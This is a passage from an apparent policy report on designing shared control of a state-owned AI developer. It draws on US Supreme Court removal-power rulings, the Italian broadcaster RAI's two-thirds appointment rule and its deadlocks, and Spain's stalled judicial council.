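A contact log could reveal conversations like those alleged at Intel, which became public only through a lawsuit. But the log depends on people reporting the calls they would most like to hide. Requiring both the official and the company to keep a log would help, because an auditor could look for calls that appear in only one of them.

Recorded votes show who approved an appointment or a release, but they would not have revealed the cheaper loans from Italy's state-owned banks. They may also help someone trying to capture the voting body, because the nearly free bribery scheme Dal Bó describes works only if the briber can see how everyone voted.

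The bank studies provide better evidence for keeping detailed records of what a company does and letting independent researchers analyse them. Sapienza relied on a confidential register of loans, and Carvalho on a government registry of employment contracts. A state-owned developer could give researchers its records of who applied for access, who received it and at what price.

This method needs many observations. Sapienza's estimate of party influence used 26,698, whereas a developer might release only four models a year. But those models answer millions of questions, so researchers could ask a state-owned model and several private ones the same questions about the government before and after a new minister took office. If the state-owned model's refusal rate rose from 5% to 12% while the private models' rose from 5% to 6%, the researchers would need to explain the state-owned model's additional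 increase of six percentage points. They would still not know whether the minister had ordered the change or the staff had made it on their own to please the minister.

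## US court rulings on appointing and removing consent holders

A consent holder has little power to refuse the government if it can dismiss them at will. Congress used to protect members of many federal commissions by letting the President dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. Since June 2026 the Supreme Court has treated that protection as unconstitutional for bodies that exercise executive power, and older rulings prevent Congress from filling the seats itself. These rulings determine what a federal statute may provide, but they are not evidence about which designs prevent capture.

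### One President and no council

When President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025, the law allowed him to do so only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." He alleged none of these, and said instead that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, but in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court held six to three that the restriction was unconstitutional. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld it.

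Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single President. He argued that the framers had deliberately rejected something close to a multi-key executive, the system in almost every early state, where the governor could act only with a council's consent. Alexander Hamilton objected that putting several people in charge tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because the public cannot tell whom to blame. This was an eighteenth-century version of the worry that divided control lets people exercise influence without being accountable for it.

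The President needs officers to help carry out the laws. In Roberts's view, they use the President's power, and he can answer for it only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found the same view in the First Congress. In 1789 it deleted a clause that seemed to grant the President power to dismiss the secretary of foreign affairs, and replaced it with wording that assumed he already had that power. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before the President could dismiss a postmaster.

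*Humphrey's Executor* avoided applying *Myers* by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts answered that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them for penalties, and that all of this is executive work.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, replied that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. She read the 1789 debate as settling whether the Senate had to agree to a dismissal, not whether Congress could limit the grounds for one. Roberts considered these the same question. Sotomayor also pointed out that Congress and Presidents of both parties had created commissions with protected members since 1887. Presidents still influenced those commissions by choosing their chairs and shaping their budgets.

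The two sides also disagree about what makes government accountable, but neither offers measurements. Sotomayor admits that nobody on the Court knows for certain whether the ruling will make government more responsive or more oppressive. She takes this as a reason to leave the choice to Congress and the President.

The closest founding-era precedent for a body that spans several branches is the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed the national debt. Its five members were three cabinet secretaries, the Vice President and the Chief Justice. Sotomayor argued that the commission was partly independent because the President could not remove the Vice President or the Chief Justice. Roberts replied that the President could have removed them from the commission while leaving them in their main jobs. If Roberts is right, the President could also remove a judge from a federal AI board.

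### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Court ruled for Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the President may dismiss them only for cause. Trump had announced Cook's removal in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that five of the nine justices upheld the for-cause restriction. They left Cook in her post because Trump had not given her enough notice or a chance to respond, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

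The Fed's special status rests on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Both influenced monetary policy, and no President fully controlled either. Private stockholders chose the First Bank's directors, and the President could remove only five of the Second Bank's 25. In her *Slaughter* dissent, Sotomayor quotes the *Cook* majority's statement that the founders feared even the "suspicion" of political manipulation of money. She asks why that fear should justify independence only for monetary policy, and how closely a new body would have to resemble the old banks. Justice Elena Kagan made a similar objection in 2025, writing that the Fed's independence had the same constitutional basis as that of other agencies (Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025)).

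Even the Fed's protection is limited. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the interim ruling does not decide whether Trump may lawfully dismiss Cook for cause, because the facts are still in dispute (The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Cooked Trump’s Efforts to Remove Fed Board Member Lisa Cook*). A President who documents a cause and holds a hearing might be able to remove a Fed governor.

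### The AI commission after *Slaughter*

Sanders's bill would protect the seven members of its AI commission from removal with the same words that the Court struck from the FTC's law. The protection's survival depends on whether the commission would exercise executive power.

The commission's defenders could argue that it would act as a shareholder. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, and voting at a company meeting does not clearly fit that description. But the bill would put the commission inside the Treasury and have it pursue public goals through the directors it chooses.

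An older case, *Springer v. Philippine Islands* (1928), also weighs against the commissioners. It concerned a state coal company in what was then an American territory. The local legislature had given the power to vote the government's shares to a committee of three: the governor-general and the leaders of the two legislative chambers. The Court held that voting the shares was executive work because it was neither legislative nor judicial, so legislators could not do it. The case interpreted the territory's founding statute, but its reasoning fits the AI commission closely. A court would therefore probably strike down the commissioners' protection.

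The President could then dismiss the three members from outside his party and leave their seats empty. The remaining four would satisfy the party cap and probably form a quorum. Sotomayor described this evasion in her dissent, citing the FTC as her example.

The President could also dismiss uncooperative members of his own party, so all seven members would depend on him. He can remove members alone, but he needs the Senate to replace them, and under Sanders's bill he also needs the congressional leaders who write the lists.

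A higher threshold would therefore still have some effect, as the table shows for a commission with seven seats.

| Rule for decisions | Result if the President dismisses all three members from outside his party |
|---|---|
| Majority of those present, with a quorum of four | The remaining four decide, and three votes are enough |
| Two thirds of the members in office | The remaining four decide, and three votes are enough |
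| Five votes, however many seats are filled | Nothing passes |
| Quorum must include two members from outside the largest party | The commission cannot meet |

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists quorum and supermajority rules among the options Congress still has, but warns that they could slow or stop an agency's work. Under such rules, an attempt to capture an agency would result in a deadlock like the Federal Election Commission's.

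At an AI company, that deadlock would normally leave the sitting directors in office until somebody elected successors. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, by default requires a majority of the voting shares for a quorum at a shareholders' meeting. If the commission could not vote its 50%, the other shareholders would fall just short of a quorum even if all of them attended. A President who liked the directors chosen by an earlier commission could therefore keep them in office by paralysing the commission.

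If a court struck down the commissioners' protection from removal, it would probably leave the rest of the statute standing. In earlier removal cases the Court cut out the invalid restriction and kept the agency, and Roberts defended that practice in *Slaughter*. The commission would then keep half the votes in the AI industry, but the President could remove its members at will. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned that Congress would struggle to take back powers it had given to agencies it believed were independent. The President could veto the attempt, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers.

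Drafters could write a fallback into the original law, such as a clause under which the state's shares lose their votes if a court strikes down the commissioners' protection. Courts usually give weight to such instructions, but nobody has tested one in this setting.

### Party caps, lists and other open questions

*Slaughter* was about the President's power to dismiss officials. It did not strike down party-balance rules or congressional lists of nominees, which restrict whom he may appoint. These limits probably survive for now, but they cannot protect anyone from dismissal.

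Courts have not settled how far Congress may narrow the President's choice of appointees. In *Myers*, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress could set qualifications for an office unless they were so narrow that Congress in effect picked the person. A cap of four members per party leaves the President millions of candidates. In 1993 a federal appeals court declined to rule on the Federal Election Commission's party cap, reasoning that the President might have chosen the same people without it.

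Lists are riskier, especially under Sanders's bill, which would let a leader submit a single name. The law on choosing the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, is a safer model. Under that law, a congressional commission recommends at least three people, and the President may ask for more names. Presidents have often claimed that such lists are only advice, and a court might agree.

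The Court also did not settle how far its reasoning applies to officials below the top of an agency. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) predicts challenges to removal protections for lower-ranking officers and civil servants. If courts treated a state-owned developer as part of the government, its chief executive might count as such an officer. Courts could then strike down a rule that four of five directors must agree to a dismissal, or the President might claim the power to dismiss the chief executive directly.

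### Consent rights for Congress

Congress cannot avoid these problems by appointing the consent holders itself. Congressional leaders originally appointed four of the Federal Election Commission's six voting members, and the President appointed the other two. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) held that people who exercise significant authority under federal law are officers of the United States. The President must appoint such officers with the Senate's consent, although Congress may let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint lesser officers. Congress then rewrote the law to have the President nominate all six commissioners.

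Congress also cannot control such officers by keeping the power to dismiss them. A 1985 budget law let the Comptroller General determine spending cuts that the President had to carry out. Congress could remove the Comptroller General for causes such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. It could do so by joint resolution, which goes to the President for signature like a bill. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove is under its control, even if Congress has never used that power, and so may not execute the laws.

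The case closest to a multi-key company concerned Washington's two main airports. Congress leased them to an authority that Virginia and the District of Columbia had set up, on condition that the authority accept a review board of nine members of Congress. The board could veto the budget, bond issues and the choice of chief executive. Congress said the nine served as individuals representing airport users, and the authority's directors formally appointed them from lists that congressional leaders supplied.

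In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the Court held that the board was an agent of Congress despite these arrangements. Its veto was unconstitutional whether it was executive or legislative, because Congress's agents cannot use executive power and Congress can legislate only through a bill that passes both chambers and goes to the President. Congress then limited the board to making recommendations and delaying decisions, but an appeals court struck down that version too in 1994.

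The appeals court that declined to rule on the party cap held in the same case that two congressional officials could not sit on the Federal Election Commission, even as non-voting members, because it thought their presence alone could influence the other members.

Congress can still hold a consent right over an AI developer's decisions by making prohibition the default. A statute could forbid the developer to release model weights unless a new law allows it, or make its authority to train frontier models expire every year unless renewed. Either chamber could then block the activity by not passing a bill. This process is slow, so it suits a few large decisions better than weekly ones.

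Congress also has more freedom to appoint people who gather information than people who make decisions. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court allowed congressional appointees to investigate and report, because that work helps Congress legislate. So an audit body outside the company could read a developer's logs and test its models, even if opposition leaders had chosen its members. Forethought's idea of sharing access fits this ruling better than proposals that give legislators votes.

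### Ways round the limits

The Court's exception for the Fed probably would not cover an AI commission modeled on it. The exception depends on the role of the First and Second Banks in monetary policy, and training AI models has no such history. The parallel with the Second Bank, a company in which the government owned a minority stake, is superficial. Giving the shares to the Fed itself would be no safer, because it might endanger the Fed's own protection. Jones Day notes that the justices left open how much executive power the Fed may hold while the President cannot dismiss its governors at will.

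A state or group of states has more freedom than the federal government to divide control, because *Slaughter* concerns federal executive power. States may divide their own executives, and many elect their governor and attorney general separately. A state could buy shares in an AI developer and require several parties to agree on how to vote them. The Washington airports authority shows that an interstate version can be legal. At the time of the case, Virginia, the District of Columbia, Maryland and the President appointed its 11 directors, and the Court struck down only the review board.

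The difficulty grows if Congress gives states the shares or instructs them how to use them. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court objected to having local officials run a federal programme outside the President's control. States acting on their own would avoid that objection, but they would have to buy a meaningful stake with their own money and would still face federal regulation.

A private trust could also hold the shares for the public's benefit. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used a trust with three independent trustees to hold shares in AIG, an insurer the government had rescued. The shares carried more than three quarters of the votes, and the Treasury was the trust's beneficiary. But the trust was temporary and never had to withstand a President who wanted control of the votes.

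*Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) limits how much control the government can keep over such a trust. Michael Lebron sued the passenger railway Amtrak for rejecting his political billboard. Amtrak answered that it was a private company, and its statute said it was not a government agency. The Court held that a corporation counts as part of the government in constitutional rights cases if the government creates it by special law, for public purposes, and permanently keeps the power to appoint a majority of its directors. In 2015 the Court also treated Amtrak as governmental in a separation-of-powers case.

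A trust that Congress creates, with trustees whom the President appoints, would probably not count as private under this test. The trustees might then be officers whom the President can dismiss. If the trustees choose their own successors, the trust looks private and the President has no obvious power to dismiss them, but voters lose their influence. Making the arrangement temporary would also help, though the Court has not specified how long "temporary" can last. An existing AI company would be less likely than Amtrak to count as government, even if the state held half its shares, because Congress did not create it.

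The remaining possibility is to write consent rights into the company's charter. The charter could create a special share whose holder must approve any release of model weights. That share could go to a university, a state pension fund or a group of trustees like those that some AI companies already have. The right would come from corporate law, so its holder would not need to hold a federal office. In Delaware, the other shareholders generally cannot weaken the special rights of a class of shares without that class's consent. This rule would also bind a government that later bought ordinary shares.

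The special share is legally the most promising of the four options, but it works only if the holder is outside the federal government. The President can instruct a Treasury official who holds the share, and the airports case would probably bar Congress from reserving it for members of Congress. Congress could also override the charter by statute. Sanders's bill would partly do so, because its stock tax would also give the state half of the special class.

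## RAI, the Italian parties and the two-thirds rule

American law limits how far Congress can divide control of a federal company. Italy's parliament has faced fewer limits, and since 1975 it has repeatedly rearranged control of RAI, the state broadcaster. Some of its rules give each party its own posts, much as Italy's parties once had their own state banks. Since 2004 another rule has required the government to win opposition votes for one top post, the company's president.

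### From the government to the parties

Until the mid-1970s the government controlled RAI through a state holding company, and the Christian Democrats led every government. In 1974 the Constitutional Court ruled that a public broadcasting monopoly was acceptable only if the executive did not dominate it. The reform law of 1975 therefore moved oversight to parliament. A commission of deputies and senators, with seats roughly in proportion to party strength, would set programme guidelines and elect 10 of RAI's 16 directors.

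The parties divided RAI among themselves, although the commission could have chosen directors without party ties. Rai 1 and its news programme, TG1, stayed with the Christian Democrats, while Rai 2 and TG2 went to the Socialists. Rai 3 went on air in 1979, and by the late 1980s its newsroom was close to the Communists. Smaller parties got lesser posts.

The word for this, *lottizzazione*, literally means dividing land into building plots. In an old joke, RAI hires two Christian Democrats, a Socialist, a Communist and one person who can do the job. Bruno Vespa, who ran TG1 in the early 1990s, openly called the Christian Democrats his "reference publisher".

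Lottizzazione could reasonably be defended because it let viewers choose among newsrooms with different loyalties and gave the Communists a voice on television, even though they were never in the national government in those years. But the parties had little reason to check one another. A Socialist who objected to the Christian Democrats' choice of editor at TG1 could expect the Christian Democrats to object to the Socialists' choice at TG2. Vote-trading theory predicts this kind of bargain.

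After corruption scandals destroyed the governing parties, a 1993 law let the speakers of the two chambers of parliament choose a smaller board of five. The speakers formally had to agree, but both usually came from the governing majority, so they were not independent of each other. The board could also keep operating without most of its members. When three of the five directors resigned in late 2002, the other two carried on for several months.

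### What viewers did when the news changed

In 2001 the national government passed from the centre-left to the centre-right under Silvio Berlusconi, who also owned Mediaset, the largest private broadcaster. In *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, Durante and Knight (2012) used this change to study political influence over RAI. They measured news content by how long politicians from each side spoke on the main news programmes, and used surveys from before and after the change to see which programmes people with different political views preferred.

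RAI's news shifted to the right after the change of government. In response, right-leaning viewers became more likely to choose public channels, while left-leaning viewers moved towards Rai 3. This switching partly offset the shift in what the audience as a whole saw.

To see how the offset works, suppose 100 left-leaning people watch a channel that raises right-wing politicians' share of speaking time from 40% to 60%. If 50 of them switch to a channel where that share is 30%, the group's average exposure rises only to 45%.

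Speaking time is an imperfect measure of bias because new ministers make more news than the people they replaced. A comparison with private competitors, like the one in the bank studies, would help less here because the largest private broadcaster, Mediaset, belonged to the new prime minister. If Mediaset also became more favourable to him, the comparison would understate the change at RAI. The study also covers a period when the speakers chose the board, so it cannot show whether a supermajority rule would have protected the newsrooms.

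The viewers' response suggests a benefit of lottizzazione. People who disliked the new TG1 could turn to Rai 3 because another party had shaped that channel. People who depend on a single state-owned AI model, for example to deal with a tax office, would have no alternative.

### Separate seats and shared consent

A 2004 law, named after the communications minister Maurizio Gasparri, introduced the two-thirds rule. It created a board of nine directors. The parliamentary commission elected seven, and the economy ministry named the other two, including the president. The president could take office only if two thirds of the commission approved.

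The law thus set different voting rules for the directors and the president. When the commission elected the seven directors, each of its 40 members voted for only one candidate. Any six members who voted together could be sure of a seat, because the other 34 could not give seven rival candidates six votes each. A party with six members could therefore elect a director without support from other parties. A president, by contrast, needed the support of 27 members.

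Matteo Renzi's government changed the rules again in 2015. It cut the board to seven members and gave more power to a chief executive, whom the board appoints on the proposal of the shareholders' meeting. The Treasury owns nearly all the shares, so the government in effect makes that proposal. These rules still apply.

| Post | Who chooses | Can the opposition block the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Four directors | The Chamber and the Senate elect two each, and each member votes for one name | No, but it can win seats of its own |
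| Two directors | The government | No |
| One director | RAI's employees | No |
| Chief executive | The board, on the Treasury's proposal | Only with a majority of the board |
| News editors | The chief executive, unless two thirds of the board object | Only with five of the seven directors |
| President | The board picks one of its members, and two thirds of the parliamentary commission must approve | Yes |

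The opposition's only real veto is over the choice of president, who is supposed to be acceptable to both sides and to guarantee fair treatment on a board that the governing parties will probably control. But the chief executive manages the company, and the president's powers are modest.

The two-thirds requirement for news editors applies to blocking an appointment rather than approving one. Blocking takes five of the seven directors, so a chief executive with three allies on the board can appoint almost anyone. A statute could require two thirds in both places and look balanced, even though one rule protects the opposition and the other protects the chief executive.

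### How earlier presidents won approval

The two-thirds rule caused a deadlock when it was first used, in 2005. The oldest director, Sandro Curzi, filled in until the parties agreed on a president. Curzi was a left-wing journalist who had run TG3 and owed his seat to a Communist party, although Berlusconi's centre-right was in government. After about three months the commission approved Claudio Petruccioli, a politician from the centre-left opposition and the sort of president the rule's defenders had wanted.

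The two-thirds rule worked less well in 2018, when a government of the League and the Five Star Movement backed the journalist Marcello Foa. He fell short in August because Forza Italia, Berlusconi's party, withheld its votes, but he stayed on the board and continued to coordinate its meetings as senior member. In September Forza Italia changed its mind, and Foa got 27 votes out of 40, exactly the number he needed.

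Forza Italia was in opposition nationally but allied with the League in many regions. The centre-left Democratic Party, the other large opposition party, still objected to Foa. A governing coalition can therefore satisfy a supermajority rule by winning over whichever opposition party is closest to it. If a state-owned AI developer had a similar rule, the rule's drafters would have to decide whose consent was supposed to protect the public, since the opposition may include a party that expects to join the government next year.

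### Two years without a president

Giorgia Meloni's government had no such partner in the opposition when it put forward Simona Agnes for president in September 2024. Forza Italia, now a governing party, supported Agnes, who already held one of the government's two seats on the new board. The other seat went to Giampaolo Rossi, who is close to Meloni's party, Brothers of Italy. He became chief executive, an appointment that did not need the opposition's votes.

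The commission now had 42 seats, so Agnes needed 28 votes, and any 15 members could block her. Sixteen opposition members later resigned together. Without their votes, she could have received at most 26, two short of the threshold.

According to La Notizia's *Vigilanza Rai, La Russa punta alla nomina entro martedì*, the governing parties stopped attending the commission's meetings so that it could not vote down their candidate. They did not put forward anyone else. Without them, the commission lacked a quorum, and a thirteenth session failed for this reason in February 2026.

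By staying away, the governing parties gained something close to a veto of their own. The opposition could refuse Agnes under the two-thirds rule, but the governing parties could keep her candidacy alive by denying the commission the quorum it needed to refuse her formally. Their absence also prevented the commission from doing much of its other work, such as questioning RAI's managers. By custom the commission's chair comes from the opposition, so governing parties may not mind very much when the commission cannot meet.

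In the meantime the oldest director again served as acting president, this time Antonio Marano, a former League politician. By November 2026 he had held the position for about two years, according to il Giornale's *Vigilanza Rai, è stallo per il muro della sinistra*. The law protected the opposition from a permanent president it had not approved, but the acting president came from a governing party.

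### Forty-two resignations

On 2 July 2026 the 16 opposition members resigned together. Their chair, Barbara Floridia of the Five Star Movement, blamed a "systematic boycott" by the right. The centre-right members then resigned too, saying the left had "occupied, hijacked and exploited" the commission. All 42 seats were empty by the end of the day.

The opposition blames the deadlock on the majority, which it says chose a partisan candidate, failed to find the votes and then disabled parliament's oversight of RAI to avoid a defeat. The majority regards Agnes as impartial and blames the left for rejecting her. Stefania Craxi, who leads Forza Italia's senators, argued in November that the commission is above all a tool for the opposition, so by staying away the opposition was giving up its own means of control.

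Craxi's argument has some merit, since the opposition gains little from an empty commission. But it doesn't fit the previous two years well, because the majority's absences had already left the opposition with a tool it could not use. The majority has a better argument about Agnes herself. A party with a veto over the president may not use it in good faith, and it can call any candidate partisan. Outsiders cannot easily tell a principled refusal from an obstructive one, particularly when the vote never takes place.

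Italian President Sergio Mattarella called it "unacceptable" that the commission could not do its job. The speakers of the two chambers, Ignazio La Russa and Lorenzo Fontana, can appoint its members but normally follow the parties' suggestions. Opposition parties refused to suggest names. ANSA's *La Russa, tra i partiti nessuna intesa su Vigilanza Rai* reports that La Russa said on 13 November that he and Fontana would therefore pick the members themselves. To avoid choosing opponents they liked, they would start with the leader of each parliamentary group that had given no names, then take the deputy leader, and so on down.

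This method limits favouritism, but appointees can still refuse to serve. Members from most opposition parties planned to resign again as soon as they were appointed. Azione, a small centrist party, promised to stay. Its leader, Carlo Calenda, thought it "demented" to approach an election with no commission in place. The commission also sets the rules for political airtime on RAI during campaigns, and Italy is due to vote in 2027. But Calenda ruled out letting Azione's Matteo Richetti chair the commission.

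La Russa first aimed to form the commission on Tuesday 24 November. The day before, he told reporters that the names would come on Wednesday (ANSA, *La Russa, mercoledì i nomi dei componenti della commissione di Vigilanza Rai*). By early December, there was no confirmed report that he and Fontana had appointed anyone.

### Sharing, stalling and the caretaker

Three things have gone wrong at RAI, and not all of them come from the two-thirds rule. The first is shared capture. The governing coalition still divides posts among its members. Brothers of Italy has the chief executive, Forza Italia was supposed to get the presidency, and the League has the acting president. These shares come from government nominations and from elections in which each party can win its own seats. The two-thirds rule has kept Forza Italia from getting the presidency, but it could also increase lottizzazione, the division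 of posts among parties, if the opposition traded its consent for something like control of two newsrooms.

The deadlock mainly weakened oversight. RAI kept broadcasting, and its chief executive kept making decisions, some of them controversial. *Report*, RAI's best-known investigative programme, returned in autumn 2026 without its presenter, Sigfrido Ranucci, whom the company had removed in late August. The first episode drew 6.6% of the audience, down from 9.3% a year earlier, according to La Notizia's *Rai, La Russa e Fontana pronti alle nomine in Vigilanza*.

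In another dispute, a staff committee at the news channel RaiNews24 complained about how management handled an investigation into property linked to the family of Fabio Rampelli, a Brothers of Italy deputy. The committee claims that managers cut the planned questions to one and broadcast a video Rampelli had made himself. Adnkronos' *Bufera a RaiNews24 sull'inchiesta su Fabio Rampelli* reports that Rampelli denies wrongdoing and called the investigation "fake news". A working commission could have summoned the managers and asked who gave the instruction.

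Neither case shows that the government ordered anything, and neither concerns the acting president, so the evidence that the government has influenced RAI through the acting president is weak. But the deadlock is clearly more comfortable for the governing parties because they can wait for Agnes's approval with an ally as acting president.

The oldest director also took over as caretaker in 2005, but that director, Curzi, came from the opposition, whereas Marano came from a governing party. The government reached a deal within about three months under Curzi and had not reached one after two years under Marano. Bargaining theory would predict this difference, because a government in no hurry to replace the caretaker has less reason to compromise. However, two cases are too few to show that the caretaker's party was the cause, especially since Italian politics changed a great deal in between.

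A government that expects a deadlock can manipulate a rule that picks the caretaker by age, by nominating a director old enough to get the post. For an AI developer, drawing the caretaker by lot would be harder to manipulate, and a limit of, say, 90 days would stop a temporary appointment from turning into a full term.

Drafters could also remove the advantage of staying away from the vote. It could be held on a fixed date regardless of attendance, with absent members counted as voting no. A candidate who fell short twice would have to be replaced. The two sides would still not be forced to agree, but the majority would have to accept a recorded defeat and move on to another candidate.

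### A threshold that falls

The governing parties want to change the rule. Under a bill in the Senate, the president would still need two thirds of the commission in the first two ballots, but from the third, more than half of all members (22 of 42) would be enough. The governing parties could reach 22 without opposition votes.

The choice of caretaker during a deadlock would change the bargaining. Suppose the governing parties value their own candidate at 10 and a compromise candidate at 6. They cannot get their own candidate under the present rule, so they must choose between compromise and further deadlock. They will wait if deadlock means a friendly caretaker, which might be worth 7 to them, but will compromise if it means a hostile one, which might be worth only 3.

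Now suppose the threshold falls after two failed ballots, and the delay and embarrassment of each failure lower the governing parties' payoff by 1. Their own candidate is still worth 8 to them, more than the compromise, whoever the caretaker is. They would compromise only if each failed ballot lowered their payoff by more than 2. If the commission can hold three ballots in a week, the loss will probably be much smaller.

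A falling threshold can still be useful in some cases. Italy elects its president by a two-thirds majority in the first three ballots and an absolute majority afterwards. Francesco Cossiga in 1985 and Carlo Azeglio Ciampi in 1999 both won on the first ballot with broad support. The vote is secret and involves about a thousand electors, so party leaders cannot be sure that their own side will stay loyal in a later round. They can control the votes of a parliamentary commission's 26 members much more easily.

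Supporters of the reform can reasonably answer that an unlimited veto has left RAI without a confirmed president for two years. They also say the bill repairs the damage done by Renzi's law by moving power from the government to parliament, as Secolo d'Italia's *Riforma Rai, primo passo al Senato* (2026) explains. This claim recalls the 1975 reform. But in a parliamentary system the same parties normally control both the government and the majority in parliament, so moving an appointment from one to the other may change little. It matters more whether the governing parties have enough votes to decide alone.

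A falling threshold would defeat the purpose of a supermajority for some decisions at an AI developer. If publishing model weights required five of seven votes at first but only four two days later, four trustees could get their way by waiting. A falling threshold is better suited to filling posts that can't be left vacant, and then only if the delay before it falls is long enough to be damaging.

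The Senate's environment and public works committee finished voting on amendments to the bill on 30 September 2026. Senate leaders put the bill on the agenda for the full chamber on 26 November, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ddl Rai*. On 9 October the committee still had to approve the final text and was waiting for the budget committee, which was worried that some of the changes would cost public money.

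The Senate sat for almost six hours on 26 November (Radio Radicale, *Seduta 481ª (XIX legislatura)*, 2026), but there is no confirmed report that it debated or passed the RAI bill that day. A week earlier, La Russa had described the reform as still awaiting a decision in committee and said he would prefer it to pass before the election.

### What European law requires

The Democratic Party answers that the only acceptable reform is one that fully applies the European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024. Stefano Graziano, who led the party's members on the commission, says Italy already faces an EU infringement procedure over the act. The act's rules on public broadcasters have applied since August 2025.

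The act requires member states to keep public broadcasters editorially independent and to give them adequate, predictable funding. States must appoint a broadcaster's head or board through open and transparent procedures, using criteria set out in law in advance. Terms must be long enough to protect independence. A state may dismiss a head or board member early only in exceptional cases, when they no longer meet conditions set beforehand in national law, and anyone dismissed must be able to challenge the decision in court.

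None of this requires a two-thirds vote or gives the opposition a veto. A government could publish the criteria, invite applications, hold hearings and then have its own majority choose an ally. Whether that would comply with the act depends on how strictly the European Commission and the courts interpret the duty to guarantee independence. A two-thirds vote held behind closed doors, after party leaders had shared out the posts, would probably conflict with the act despite its broad support. The European rules mainly cover how appointees are chosen and how secure they are in their posts afterwards, while the Italian argument is mostly about who chooses them.

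The protection against early dismissal may cause the reform more trouble. The present board took office in autumn 2024 for a three-year term. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ddl Rai* reports that the budget committee queried a provision that would start the selection of a new board within 30 days of the law taking effect. If the law passed in early 2027, parliament might replace the directors months before their terms end, without accusing any of them of wrongdoing.

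The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar manoeuvre in 2014, after Hungary replaced its data-protection supervisor with a new authority and so ended the supervisor's term early. The court held that this violated the independence that EU law required, even though Hungary had acted through a general reform. The case concerned a regulator under different legislation, so it does not decide what would happen at RAI, but its reasoning would apply to an AI developer whose trustees have fixed terms. Unless new appointment rules take effect only after those terms expire, a majority that cannot legally dismiss the trustees can remove them by reforming the board.

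## Supermajority appointments in Spain and limits on politicians in Germany

RAI's two-thirds rule covers a single post with modest powers. Spain applies a three-fifths rule to every member of the council that chooses its senior judges, and the main parties once went more than five years without agreeing on the members. Germany's Constitutional Court responded to party influence at a public broadcaster by limiting how many seats politicians could hold. Neither the council nor the broadcaster is a company, but the drafters of an AI developer's statutes could apply either rule to its board.

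### Three fifths of each chamber

Spain's General Council of the Judiciary appoints Supreme Court judges and the presidents of other important courts. It has 20 members, who serve five-year terms, and a voting president whom they elect. Each chamber of parliament picks ten members, six judges and four other jurists, as Onda Cero's *El PP mantiene la mayoría absoluta en el Senado* explains. Each choice needs three fifths of the chamber, or 161 of 267 votes in the present Senate. A single party rarely has that many, so in practice the two largest parties have to agree.

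Judges elected the twelve judicial members until 1985, when a Socialist government gave parliament the power to fill those seats too. The Constitutional Court upheld the change in 1986, but warned that parliament would frustrate the constitution's purpose if it simply divided the seats among the parties. The court also saw a risk that elections by judges could bring political divisions into the courts.

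### Five and a half years without a deal

A few weeks before the council's term ended on 4 December 2018, the Socialists and the conservative People's Party agreed on a new council and on its president, Manuel Marchena. Then a message leaked in which the People's Party's Senate spokesman told colleagues that the deal would let them control the Supreme Court's criminal chamber "from behind". That chamber tries ministers and members of parliament. Marchena withdrew and the deal collapsed.

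Afterwards the People's Party wanted to start by having judges elect the twelve judicial members again, while the government insisted on renewing the council before discussing any reform. Talks broke down in 2022 over an unrelated matter, the government's plan to rewrite the crime of sedition. A People's Party speaker later told the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house, that a government that had broken so many conventions could not expect the usual kind of renewal deal.

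The default outcome at first favoured the People's Party. The expired council dated from 2013, when the party had an absolute majority in parliament, and conservatives still outnumbered progressives on it. The council continued to fill senior posts for more than two years. An opponent in the Congreso de los Diputados accused the party of using the blockade to place conservatives in the highest courts.

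In March 2021, Parliament passed *Ley Orgánica 4/2021, de 29 de marzo* (2021), which stops a council whose term has expired from appointing Supreme Court judges or court presidents. The council can still do routine work such as inspecting courts and disciplining judges. Fifty deputies from Vox, a far-right party, challenged the law, but the Constitutional Court upheld the limits in *Sentencia 128/2023, de 2 de octubre de 2023* (2023).

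Supreme Court judges kept retiring and nobody could replace them. In April 2023, The Perspective's *Justice delayed justice denied* reported that 14% of the court's posts were vacant (about 11 of 79), which would likely mean 1,000 fewer rulings a year. Democracy Reporting International's *Spain’s Elections and the Rule of Law* put the figure at more than 30% (at least 24 posts). The lower figure may already have been out of date.

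The People's Party held out for three more years, although delay no longer brought it new appointments. One likely reason is that the vacancies mostly hurt litigants and overworked judges, who had no vote on the council's members. Another is that a party expecting to win the next election can hope for better terms afterwards. Two shorter deadlocks, in 1995–96 and 2006–08, ended soon after general elections. Drafters who want a default to force a compromise should therefore check that it hurts those whose consent is required.

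The voting rule cannot be the whole explanation either, because in 2021 the same two parties agreed on new members for the Constitutional Court, the audit court and the ombudsman's office, which also required large majorities. They differed over the judicial council because they disagreed about how to choose its members, and probably because it controls so many careers.

### Ten seats each

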